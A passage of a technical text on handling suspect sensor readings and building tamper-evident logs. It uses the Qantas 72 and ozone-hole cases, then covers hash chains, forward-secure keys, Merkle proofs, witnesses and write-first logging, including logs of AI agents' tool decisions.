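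A 2008 accident shows what can happen when a sensor returns to use automatically. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, had three units that each supplied an angle of attack. Its flight computers normally used the average of the first two. If either deviated from the other values, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found that one unit began sending brief false values marked as valid. The computers could not correctly handle false values 1.2 seconds apart, and two minutes after the fault began they pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

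This was the only such case in more than 28 million flight hours. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that Airbus redesigned the method so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it. Using the median of the three values at every moment would also have kept the false ones out, because the other two units worked normally. In general, a sensor should have to pass its tests for some time before it leaves quarantine, and each new failure should restart that period.

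### Choosing a substitute

Suppose the tank's outlet pump is off and water flows in at 2.4 m³ an hour, raising the level by 20 mm a minute. The level sensor is quarantined for ten minutes. The table compares four substitutes, first if the inflow continues throughout and then if it stops after four minutes.

| Substitute | Error after ten minutes, inflow continues | Error after ten minutes, inflow stops after four |
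|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | 200 mm | 80 mm |
| Continue the last trend | 0 mm | 120 mm |
| Add up the metered flow, with a 2% error | 4 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Use a second level sensor accurate to 3 mm | 3 mm | 3 mm |

Holding the last value is acceptable for a quantity that changes slowly, but it is the worst choice while the tank fills. Continuing the trend looks perfect until the rate changes. The flow-based estimate tracks the level both before and after the change, but its accuracy depends on the size of the total flows as well as the difference between them. If 12 m³ an hour came in and 9.6 went out, the level would rise just as fast, but 2 per cent errors in opposite directions in the two flow readings would make the estimate wrong by 36 mm after ten minutes.

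Every substitute except the second sensor also needs an expiry time. If the control program can tolerate an error of 20 mm, it can hold the last value for one minute or use the flow-based estimate for 50 minutes. When that time runs out, it should close the inlet. The estimate must start from the last confirmed level, because the reading just before the flag may already have been false.

The program has to mark the value as an estimate in the model's input. If it holds the last level without marking it, a model that predicts overflow from recent levels will calculate a rise of zero and predict that the tank will never overflow. With the flow-based estimate, the water-balance residual is always zero because the program calculated the level from the same flows. A check that treats that zero as agreement between two instruments will miss a false flow reading.

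An engineer can give the model three extra inputs: whether the level is an estimate, how old the last confirmed level is and how large the error could be. These help only if the model's training data included periods when estimates replaced readings. A fixed rule outside the model is simpler and easier to test. If the inlet should close at 800 mm and the estimate is 785 mm with a possible error of 20 mm, the level could already be 805 mm, so the rule closes the inlet. Miceli and colleagues describe operators who take the same approach with a cooling tank. If its level readings are often inaccurate, they refill it straight away instead of waiting to see the trend.

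Estimates should stay marked as estimates in the archive too. A model trained on unmarked tank levels that were estimated from flow would partly learn the estimation formula instead of how the tank behaves. Fermilab's plan includes marking periods of data as "good" so that developers can tell which are fit for training.

### The ozone hole and the flagged readings

Rejecting a real extreme reading can do as much harm as accepting a false one. The usual example is the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in May 1985. NASA's satellite team had noticed low ozone readings the year before. In the popular version, which is only partly true, NASA's software threw those readings away as errors, and NASA found the hole in its own data only after the British report.

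The Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back by the atmosphere. To calculate the amount of ozone from this, NASA's software used 21 standard atmospheric profiles, with ozone totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (One unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick.) According to NOAA, spring values over Antarctica were around 300 units in the 1950s. The software flagged any result below 180 units, according to *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate. The flag was reasonable because the calculation was unreliable so far outside the range of its profiles. The software kept flagged values out of the normal results but did not delete them.

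NASA was processing data about nine months late, so it reached the October 1983 readings only in June 1984, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* by NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018). Gavin gives the month as August. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours, soon ruled out a failing instrument and looked for ground measurements. The South Pole station, which the team trusted, had reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's values. That figure was wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the station's instrument, and the station's scientists later withdrew it.

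The British station at Halley had correct readings below 200 units but did not send its data to the international archive that NASA used. One of its scientists, Jonathan Shanklin, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values. His letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data, and there is no record that anyone forwarded it to the team that did. New South Pole data confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared, and showed its first map of the hole in August 1985.

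Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own colleagues, but the conference summary, which Gavin's article links to, supports them. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, was more critical. In an interview quoted by a reader below that article, he said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data without anyone being told. The accounts conflict on whether anyone noticed, but Farman's remedy, an automatic message giving the share of data set aside each month, would have taken almost no effort.

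Because NASA had kept the measurements, it could add profiles for lower ozone totals and recalculate the flagged values. Confirmation took about four more months after the late processing, because the one ground station the team used for comparison gave incorrect readings. A reviewer should therefore check a reference reading as carefully as the suspect one, and look for a second reference before rejecting a large group of readings that agree with each other.

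### Provoked quarantines

An attacker who knows that a system excludes suspect sensors can trick it into discarding working ones. The crude way is to disturb working sensors until the checks reject them. A subtler method is to make accurate readings look like the false ones. Suppose four gauges measure the same river level. Two accurate gauges read 2.58 and 2.63 m, differing slightly because of waves, and an attacker has set the other two to 2.30 m. The program repeatedly removes the reading furthest from the average until the rest agree. The average is 2.45 m, so it first removes 2.63. The remaining three average 2.39 m, so it then removes 2.58, leaving only the two false readings, which agree exactly.

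Kim, Tong and Thomas (2013), in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation*, show that the same thing can happen in a power grid. Control centres commonly remove the meter with the largest residual, relative to its normal spread, and then estimate the grid's state again. The researchers call a group of meters a critical set if losing all of them would make the state impossible to determine but losing only some would not. To send false readings that obey the grid's equations, and so raise no alarm, an attacker must control a whole critical set. An attacker who raises the alarm to get honest meters removed may need to control only half of one. They confirmed this in simulations of grids with 14 and 118 junctions.

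Limiting how many sensors the program can exclude at once prevents it from completing such a sequence. If *d* is the smallest number of changed readings that can imitate a different state, the true state is certain to be recoverable only when fewer than *d*/2 sensors are false. The program should therefore never exclude *d*/2 or more sensors on its own. For the four gauges, *d* is 4, so the program may exclude one. If the other three still disagree, it must stop choosing between them and switch to its fallback. Operators of a weather station network can set a similar limit for each region and each supplier, and treat a sudden rise in exclusions as an incident in itself.

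The limit gives the attacker a reason to target the fallback. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes a vehicle design that passes control to a verified backup module as soon as a detector reports a problem with the main one. This keeps the vehicle running, but it lets anyone who can trigger the detector choose which module drives. The backup must therefore be safe for as long as the attacker can keep it in use. Tsai and colleagues also warn that extra sensors of the same type do little against someone who knows how to attack that type, and they recommend using different sensors and algorithms.

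For the flood barrier, a suitable fallback is a float on the river side, out of reach from the quay, that closes the gate mechanically when the water reaches 3.0 m. It uses no gauge, network or weather feed. It cannot predict a flood, so it acts later than the model would, and the gate must be able to close before the river rises another half metre. It will also close the gate for some high waters that would have peaked below 3.50 m. But with the float in place, someone who disables every gauge can only delay the closure until the water reaches 3.0 m.

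## Building a record that shows later alteration

If the barrier closes too late, investigators will want to know what the gauges reported and what the program did with each reading. The people who run the barrier's database can edit it, and they may be to blame for the delay. Device signatures protect the gauges' messages, but not the check results, quarantine decisions and predictions that the town's computer adds. That computer should therefore keep all of them in a log that reveals any later changes.

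### The hash chain

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = SHA-256(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ *c*(*i*))

Here *c*(*i*) is record *i* in its canonical form, ‖ joins two byte strings, and SHA-256 is a standard function that produces a 32-byte hash. The chain starts from a fixed value *h*(0), such as 32 zero bytes. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) uses this formula to log decisions about AI agents, which are programs that take actions on someone's behalf. It writes each record as JSON, a common text format, under strict rules. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format for a similar log to avoid JSON's ambiguous decimal numbers.

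A toy hash function shows how the chain works. It adds the previous hash to the reading in tenths of a degree, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. For the first reading, the previous hash is 100.

| Record | Reading | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 °C | 37 × (100 + 169) = 9,953 | 953 |
| 2 | 21.9 °C | 37 × (953 + 219) = 43,364 | 364 |
| 3 | 18.4 °C | 37 × (364 + 184) = 20,276 | 276 |

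If someone later changes the second reading to 17.1 °C to hide the jump, record 2 fails the check because its hash is now 588, not the stored 364. Record 3 still passes if the checker starts from the stored 364. Replacing the stored 364 with 588 makes record 2 pass, but record 3 then fails because its hash becomes 564 instead of 276. Deleting record 2 also makes record 3 fail, because its hash becomes 069.

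The culprit can then store 564 in record 3, and the whole chain passes again. Anyone who can write to the log can do this, because the formula contains no secret. Recomputing the chain for a year of one-minute readings takes at most 525,600 hashes, which a laptop can compute in under a minute.

Truncation is even easier. If someone deletes record 3, the hashes 953 and 364 are still correct, and nothing in the log shows that a third record existed. (A crash that loses the newest records has the same effect.)

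Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a bare hash chain by editing a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The chain exposed nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the last record because each record in their format stores only the hash of the one before, so no later record held the last one's hash. But the simulated intruder cannot have recomputed the later hashes, because that would have hidden all the edits.

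### Destroying old keys

The logging computer can add a message authentication code to each hash to stop outsiders from recomputing the chain. However, an intruder who takes over the computer will find the secret key used to make the codes.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), solved this by changing the key after every record. The computer and a trusted server elsewhere start with the same secret key, *A*(1). For record *j*, the computer

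1. calculates the hash *h*(*j*) as before,
2. stores the code *Z*(*j*) = MAC(*A*(*j*), *h*(*j*)) with the record,
3. calculates the next key, *A*(*j* + 1) = hash(*A*(*j*)), and overwrites the old one.

A hash can't be reversed, so an intruder who arrives after record 1,000 and finds key 1,001 can't work out any earlier key or forge the codes of the first 1,000 records. This property is called forward security. The server still has the first key, from which it can derive all the others and check every code.

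It does not protect records written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the computer writes. It also relies on the computer destroying its old keys, but an operator who is dishonest from the start can keep copies. Cryptography also cannot stop someone from deleting the entire log. To guard against deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommend write-once storage or a paper printout.

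Truncation also remains possible, as Ma and Tsudik pointed out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008). If an intruder deletes the newest records, the remaining ones keep their valid codes. The intruder can't add records after the cut because the necessary key has been destroyed, so the log looks like that of a computer with nothing more to report. Ma and Tsudik note that the gap would show if the computer wrote records at a fixed rate, but most computers log events only when they happen. If a gauge reports every minute, a missing hour should stand out, although the intruder may blame an outage.

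Ma and Tsudik's own solution is to merge all the codes into one running tag and erase the separate codes. To delete the last ten records, an intruder would have to remove those records' codes from the tag, but both the codes and the keys that made them are gone. However, if one record is altered, the whole check fails without showing which one.

### Nitro's design and overhead

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses that disadvantage with Nitro, a system that logs the requests programs make to the Linux operating system, such as opening a file. An intruder's first requests reach the log before the intruder has full control, so Nitro has to protect each record immediately.

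Nitro merges each record's code into a running tag and then replaces the key, much as Ma and Tsudik proposed. It also periodically saves an encrypted copy of the tag. An auditor who knows the starting key can recompute these copies. If Nitro saved copies after records 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and only the third doesn't match, the first 2,000 records are intact and investigators can still use them. The copies must be encrypted because an intruder who could read the second one could delete everything after record 2,000 and restore that tag as the current one.

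Most of Nitro's speed comes from giving each processor core its own key and tag, so the cores don't wait for one another, and from moving the log out of memory in fewer, larger batches. Nitro also keeps fewer secrets in memory for an intruder to steal. On the 36-core test machine, its keys took up about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes in an earlier system, KennyLoggings.

Zhao and colleagues ran each of seven stress tests 30 times. For each system, the table shows the lowest and highest average share of log data lost across the seven tests.

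| System | Protection against tampering | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier secure logger | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit, a fast logger | No | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

The third row shows that the cryptography alone doesn't explain the result. QuickLog2 added between 16 and 895 per cent to the processor time of the programs under test. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro improved on this by 10 to 25 times under stress and by 2 to 10 times with ordinary programs such as a web browser. They chose Nitro's settings from those that kept its average overhead below 32 per cent in the stress tests. Nitro also needs around 400 megabytes of memory, most of it for the program that writes the log to disk.

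These are good results for a busy server, but a loss of 2 per cent is still a problem, because if a record disappears after its code has entered the tag, the auditor's check fails as it would after a deletion. The flood barrier produces only a few records a minute, so its load would be far lower.

A variant, Nitro-R, leaves out repeated entries, which cut the log by 88 per cent in the stress tests. Sensor logs should keep repeated entries, since a repeated value may be the only sign of a stuck gauge. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for critical infrastructure.

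### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

Forward security does not stop an operator who keeps the old keys from altering the log undetected. To expose such changes, someone else must hold a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's latest hash and length. In the temperature example, the checkpoint would be "276 after three records". If the operator changes the second reading and recomputes the rest, the third hash becomes 564, which does not match the checkpoint. If the operator deletes the third record, the length does not match. The signature prevents the operator from claiming that the holder invented the checkpoint. But if only the operator has a copy, the operator can replace it with a newly signed one.

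The idea comes from research on dating documents, where Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) described a service that could not back-date a document even if it conspired with the customer. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used their method since 1995 and prints its latest hash in the New York Times. Surety would have to replace every surviving copy of the newspaper to change an old entry unnoticed.

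A checkpoint doesn't protect records added after it. In Shaw's system, up to several hundred of the newest records were waiting for a checkpoint at any time, and a dishonest administrator could have deleted them without leaving a trace. If the flood barrier sends a checkpoint every hour, up to an hour of readings is unprotected. The program should also send one whenever it quarantines a reading or moves the gate. The holder needs to know the schedule, because an operator who wants more time to edit can send the next checkpoint late.

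### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

With a hash chain, an auditor who wants to check one old record against the latest checkpoint needs every hash after that record. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs far fewer hashes. The log hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, goes into the checkpoint in place of the chain's latest hash.

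Take eight records with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈, and write *h*₁₂ for the hash of *h*₁ and *h*₂ together. An inclusion proof for record 3 consists of three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The auditor

1. hashes record 3 to get *h*₃,
2. combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄,
3. combines *h*₁₂ with that to get *h*₁₂₃₄,
4. combines that with *h*₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

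If record 3 had changed, the hash computed from it and its proof would differ from the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 records has 20 levels of pairs, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) used trees to reduce the storage that time-stamps need and the computation needed to check them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, applied trees to logs that keep growing and are run by an untrusted operator. In a log of 80 million events, their proof that an event was present took 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

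A consistency proof shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. Suppose an auditor holds a checkpoint for three records and receives another for seven. The proof consists of *h*₁₂, *h*₃, *h*₄ and *h*₅₆₇. The auditor calculates the old root from *h*₁₂ and *h*₃, and the new root from all four hashes. If both match the roots in the checkpoints, the first three records are the same in both logs. If the operator had changed record 2 between the checkpoints, *h*₁₂ would have changed, and no single value of *h*₁₂ could have produced both roots.

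The checkpoint must state the number of records as well as the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues' program repeats the last record's hash when it needs another to complete the tree, so a tree of three records has the same root as a tree of four in which the last record appears twice. This causes no confusion in their log because every record has a sequence number.

Computing power is rarely an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine made the signatures. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 records a second with under 5 megabytes of memory.

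A more likely failure is that nobody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows which records or checkpoints will never be audited can tamper with them undetected. Whoever sends data to the log should therefore request an inclusion proof and pass the new checkpoint to an auditor straight away.

### Witnesses and split views

An operator can also keep two logs. After a flood, the town could show its insurer a log in which the gate closed at 06:02 and show the safety inspector one in which it closed at 06:20. Each log has valid checkpoints and proofs. This is called a split view, and only someone who compares checkpoints from both logs can detect it.

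Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that countersigns each checkpoint, and people accept only countersigned ones. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes the procedure. The witness keeps the last root and length it signed. When a new checkpoint arrives, it verifies the consistency proof from the old root to the new one, checks that the log has grown, and signs the new root and length. If it has already signed the insurer's version, it will refuse the inspector's, because no consistency proof can connect them.

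One witness may be bribed or hacked, so readers can require signatures from several. Suppose there are five witnesses and a checkpoint needs four signatures. Any two groups of four have at least three members in common, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting versions signed. If three signatures were enough, the two groups might share only one member, so one dishonest witness could be enough. In general, with *n* witnesses and *q* required signatures, a split view takes at least 2*q* − *n* dishonest witnesses. If *q* is high, a few offline witnesses can hold up every checkpoint.

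The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs for the certificates that identify websites. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar issued false certificates. Public logs let website owners look for certificates they did not request. A log operator signs a promise to include each new certificate within a set time, and if the operator breaks that promise, auditors can later prove it.

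Users of Certificate Transparency have to trust that somebody checks the logs' proofs and compares their checkpoints. *snaproot* (2026), a proposal for recording file hashes on a blockchain, objects that users must trust a fixed group of log operators to behave honestly. This overstates the problem, because the proofs exist to catch dishonest operators.

Ordinary witnesses verify only that new entries were added to the log without changing earlier ones, not that the entries are true. For computer hardware tests, *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) also checks the result itself, using as the witness a second device that repeats the calculation and must get exactly the same bits. Yesterday's river level can't be measured again, so the closest equivalent is a second gauge that measured it at the same time.

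### What to record about an automated decision

Even a perfectly preserved log is of little use if it records only the gate's movements, because investigators must be able to trace a decision from the readings to the result. For the town gauge's suspect drop from 2.60 to 2.50 m, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw reading | Signed message 48,214 from device 17: 2,500 mm at 06:01 |
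| Other inputs | References to the upstream, rain, forecast and soil records used |
| Check results | Signature valid; step test, version 2: failed, fall of 10 cm, tolerance 4 cm |
| Quarantine action | Level excluded; last accepted value, 2.60 m, used instead |
| Model version | Hashes of the model file, program and settings |
| Output | Predicted peak of 3.80 m; command to close |
| Approval | None required |
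| Result | Gate sensor reported "closed" at 06:09 |

The command and the result need separate fields, because a motor can fail after the program issues the command. Bindschaedler and colleagues separate what an AI agent proposed, what actually ran and what changed. They also record who approved an action and what that person saw on the screen, which would show whether a technician knew a level was only an estimate. The result arrives minutes after the decision, so the program should add it as a new record that refers to the earlier one.

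A hash identifies the model but cannot recreate it, so the town has to keep every version of the model file, or nobody will be able to run the decision again. It also has to keep camera images and other large files. These can stay outside the log as long as their hashes are in it, but if the files are lost, the log proves only that they existed.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, recording each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. One record a minute would take up roughly 270 megabytes a year.

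The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. According to Shaw, an amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. Six months is short for sensor data, since a slow drift may take a year to become noticeable.

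### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

Some records contain personal data, such as a technician's name or the number plate of a car on the quay. The town may have to delete this data later, but removing a record from a hash chain looks like tampering. The usual solution is to store the personal part elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. The town can then delete the data without breaking the chain.

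Someone may still be able to recover the data from the hash. A number plate with five letters and two digits has about 1.2 billion possible combinations, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes and look for a match. The town should therefore add a long random number to the plate before hashing, store that number with the plate, and delete both together.

Another method is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy that key when the data must be deleted. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each record's key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master key. They warn that destroying a record's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. By their formula, anyone with the master key can also recalculate the batch key, so the master key would have to be destroyed too. Independent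 random keys avoid the problem. Their log also contains a hash of the unencrypted data, so a number plate would still need the random number. They leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the EU's data-protection law. The answer may depend on what the remaining records reveal.

An operator who is allowed to delete some records might also delete others. Crosby and Wallach address this by labeling each event, for example with an expiry date, and including the labels in the tree's hashes. The operator can then delete expired events and prove that every deleted event had expired.

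### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a hash chain that several parties extend together, following a rule for agreeing on the next entry. ChainGuards, the system that Aguincha and colleagues tested on Portuguese cherries, uses a blockchain open only to members. Growers, transport firms and retailers can each run a computer with a copy of the chain, and a policy sets which of them must approve an entry. The members also agree on the rules for checking the data, such as temperature limits and permitted routes, and store them on the chain.

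On a shared ledger, a retailer can't keep out a grower's complaint or loosen the temperature limit for its own warehouse, unless the approval policy lets it act alone. With a signed log, witnesses can expose an operator who rewrites entries, but the operator still decides which entries to accept and can shut the log down. A shared ledger is therefore valuable to companies that won't accept each other's logs. If one company runs all the computers, however, the ledger is no better than that company's own log.

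The shared ledger is also slower. Aguincha and colleagues describe the overhead of ChainGuards as minimal because each transaction took about 2.15 seconds with or without its processing. But the ledger itself is slow, taking about 45,000 times as long as the 48 microseconds that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for a local log on different hardware. Most of the 2.15 seconds is probably a fixed wait for the next block, since sending readings in parallel brought the total time for 1,000 of them below a minute. A two-second delay is acceptable for monitoring cherries, but a control system that has to react within a second should write to a local log first.

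The ledger's copies do not provide independent evidence about the cherries. If a driver puts the sensor in a cool box while the fruit warms up, every member's computer receives the same 3 °C reading, applies the same rule and approves it. Aguincha and colleagues acknowledge this with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", but they still call a claim that passes the checks a fact agreed upon by the members, even though it may be false.

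ChainGuards does more to detect false data than most ledgers because it compares reports from different companies. In the pilot, the factory and the sensor company named different source lots for the same pallet. They also disagreed on the variety of cherry, though the factory's "T" was probably an internal code. But the comparison would have worked just as well on two signed logs. It was no longer possible once the pallet left for Porto, because only the sensor company supplied data after that.

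A cheaper option is to keep an ordinary log and publish only its checkpoints on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost for 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events. It was $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the same assumed prices, hourly checkpoints for the flood barrier would cost about $60,000 a year on Ethereum or $20 a year on the cheaper network. Many of the cheaper networks depend on a single company to put transactions in order, and an outage there can delay checkpoints.

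Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets strangers verify a log without first agreeing on someone to trust. They did not build a log with witnesses for comparison. Their method still requires the parties to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, because otherwise an operator could publish two versions of the log from two accounts. They accept that parties who can agree on an auditor in advance may do better with a simpler log.

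The flood barrier is such a case. The town can arrange for its insurer, the harbour authority, the safety inspector and two neighbouring towns to act as witnesses, and require signatures from four of the five. It could also publish the checkpoints on a cheap public network, in case several witnesses later turn out to have been dishonest.

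## Making sure the record is complete

Witnesses can show that nobody changed or removed an entry after they signed a checkpoint, but not that every event was recorded. Suppose the barrier's program starts the gate motor at 06:02 and the computer crashes before saving the record. After the restart, every hash matches, the record numbers have no gap, and the next checkpoint is consistent with the last, even though the motor start is missing from the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives all of them.

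### Writing first, acting afterwards

The program saves the decision to disk, waits for confirmation that the save succeeded, and only then sends the command. A crash before the save leaves neither a record nor an action, while a crash after it may leave a record of an action that never happened. That is better than an action with no record, because investigators know where to look.

The system should confirm that a record is saved only once it is on disk. Computers often report a write as finished while the data is still in memory, and copy it to disk a moment later. Forcing that copy is known as a flush. The database PostgreSQL normally waits for the flush, but operators can switch the wait off to gain speed. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a crash can then lose transactions already reported as saved, and leaves the database as if they had been cleanly cancelled. A hash chain stored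 there would become shorter without showing a break.

Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, advises against this setting if someone will act on the result, as when a cash machine pays out money. It accepts the setting for event logging. That may be reasonable for a log of website visits, but a log that has to account for what a floodgate did needs the same caution as the cash machine.

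*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that returns a signed receipt for every decision, stating whether the record has reached the disk. If a write fails, the prototype stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools and can hold back an action, such as a payment, until the record is safe. In another mode, the agent's own software is responsible for waiting, and nothing prevents the action if that software ignores a refusal.

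A second copy of the log helps only if the program also waits for each write to reach that copy. When Arslan killed the main log process while it was running and switched to the copy, one confirmed write in 40 was missing, but the log still passed verification.

### When the log is unavailable

If the disk is full or the database is down, the program can refuse to act, or it can act and leave a gap record. A gap record is a short note, saved somewhere else, that an action took place without the usual entry.

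Official rules leave this choice open. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, a copy of a rule from the US standards institute NIST, requires an alert when logging fails but lets the organisation decide whether to overwrite the oldest records, shut down or stop logging. A stricter version, in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, requires a full or partial shutdown, or reduced operation, unless there is another way to keep the log. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which adapts the rules to industrial equipment, includes the basic rule at every risk level but omits the shutdown rule even at the highest. Leaving it out seems right, since stopping a plant may be more dangerous than running it for an hour without a log.

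Once the settings are chosen, they also need to be checked. *Response to audit processing failure* (Hsiao and Wu, 2022), a draft guideline for industrial Linux systems, tells users to make the logging service suspend itself when the disk is full, but its sample settings only send a warning.

For the flood barrier, the choice depends on the command. A flood does far more harm than a missing record, so the program should close the gate even if it cannot log the decision. Before closing it, the program should try to save a gap record to a separate memory chip, with the time, the command, the reason and the number of the last normal entry, and copy that record into the chain once the log works again. Reopening the gate can usually wait, so the program should refuse that command until the log works.

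### Thirteen kinds of fault

Shaw tested how well the write-first rule works when parts of a system called Oathpost fail. Oathpost decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, for example to send an email. It saves each decision to the customer's own hash chain in PostgreSQL before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and the agent's software then either refuses the call or runs it and writes a gap record. The default is to run it, so customers who want strict enforcement have to change the setting.

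Shaw needed evidence from outside the log to find missing records. Every request carried a unique number, and the program sending the requests kept its own list of the answers. After each run, Shaw shut the decision service down so it could not add anything more, and a separate checker compared every request with the chain.

The 70 runs lasted 75 seconds each, with five runs for each of 13 kinds of fault and five without a fault. The faults included crashes, freezes, a broken or slow network connection and full storage, and most lasted from the 20th to the 40th second. Requests arrived at about 30 a second.

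| What the requester received | Requests | Found in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | All, exactly once |
| An error | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |
| Total | 155,946 | 125,400 |

No decision that a requester had received was missing, and every chain verified. Shaw then crashed the database five more times with the wait for the flush switched off, to show that the checker could detect a loss. Those crashes lost seven decisions that requesters had received, at least one in each run, but all five chains still verified. The same crash had lost none in five runs with the wait switched on.

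Shaw argues that 125,112 decisions without a loss do not show that the risk is below about one in 40,000, because the danger is concentrated in the fraction of a second around each fault, and most kinds of fault occurred only five times. All the tests ran on one laptop that was in ordinary use at the time. The faults stopped programs but never cut the power, so they did not test whether data the disk had reported as saved would survive an outage. Shaw also built both the system and the checker. The results are good evidence that the order of steps works in this program, but weaker evidence about how it would behave on other hardware.

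### Recorded but not carried out

For the 287 unanswered requests in the table, the service logged a decision but the requester never received it. Most came from runs with a slow database, where the service saved the decision after the requester had given up. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6 per cent of those delivered, arrived more than two seconds after the request. Oathpost's own client software stops waiting after two seconds, so it would already have refused the call or run it without permission.

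An entry that reads "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the action took place. In a further test with the real client software, 65 calls appeared in the records twice, once as a decision and once as a gap record. Both records were true, but anyone adding up supervised and unsupervised actions would have counted those calls in both groups. Shaw suggests two untested remedies: sending the deadline with each request, so that the service can refuse once the deadline has passed, and linking each gap record to the decision it replaced.

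A crash can also leave a program with no record of whether its last action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately interrupted AI agents' actions. Simple designs repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while the full design never did. When Xu disabled the step that checks the outside system after a restart, all 100 actions interrupted after taking effect remained unresolved.

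At the barrier, sending "close" twice does no harm, but sending "lower by 20 cm" twice lowers the gate by 40 cm. After a restart, the program should look for commands without a recorded result and read the gate's position sensor before it sends anything again.

### The cost of waiting for the disk

Waiting for every record to reach the disk limits how fast a log can grow. In Shaw's tests, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with 99 per cent of the answers arriving within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second. Each record needs the hash of the one before, so writes to the same chain have to queue. A write occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds. Flushing the record to disk took only about 2.5 milliseconds of that, messages between the program and the database took an estimated 4.5, and most of the rest was probably spent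 preparing the record. Four customers with a chain each reached a combined 273.6 decisions a second.

Beshane's prototype wrote 27,193 records a second when it kept them in memory, but only about 242 when it flushed each one to storage. Adding workers didn't help because they all queued for the same chain. The median wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

Suppose 200 sensors each report once a second. Shaw's chain could accept about 77 records a second when it did nothing else, so it would fall behind by 123 every second and have over 440,000 readings waiting after an hour. Beshane's prototype could keep up, but it would use 83 per cent of its capacity. After a one-minute interruption, 12,000 readings would be waiting, and the spare capacity of 42 a second would need almost five minutes to clear them. Even without an interruption, if all the sensors reported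 at the start of each second, the last reading would wait 0.8 seconds.

Batching removes this bottleneck. Once a second, the logging computer hashes the 200 readings into a Merkle tree, writes the readings and the tree's root as one entry in the chain, and flushes once. The hashing takes negligible time. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100 records in 0.116 milliseconds and a tree of 100,000 in 97 milliseconds, although its trees cover records that are already on disk and so don't save any flushes. With the river gauge's 88-byte messages, each batch is about 18 kilobytes.

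However, a crash can lose everything that has arrived since the last flush. The table uses Beshane's limit of 242 flushes a second.

| Time between flushes | Flushes a second | Share of capacity | Readings a crash can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; one flush per reading | 200 | 83% | Those still in the queue |
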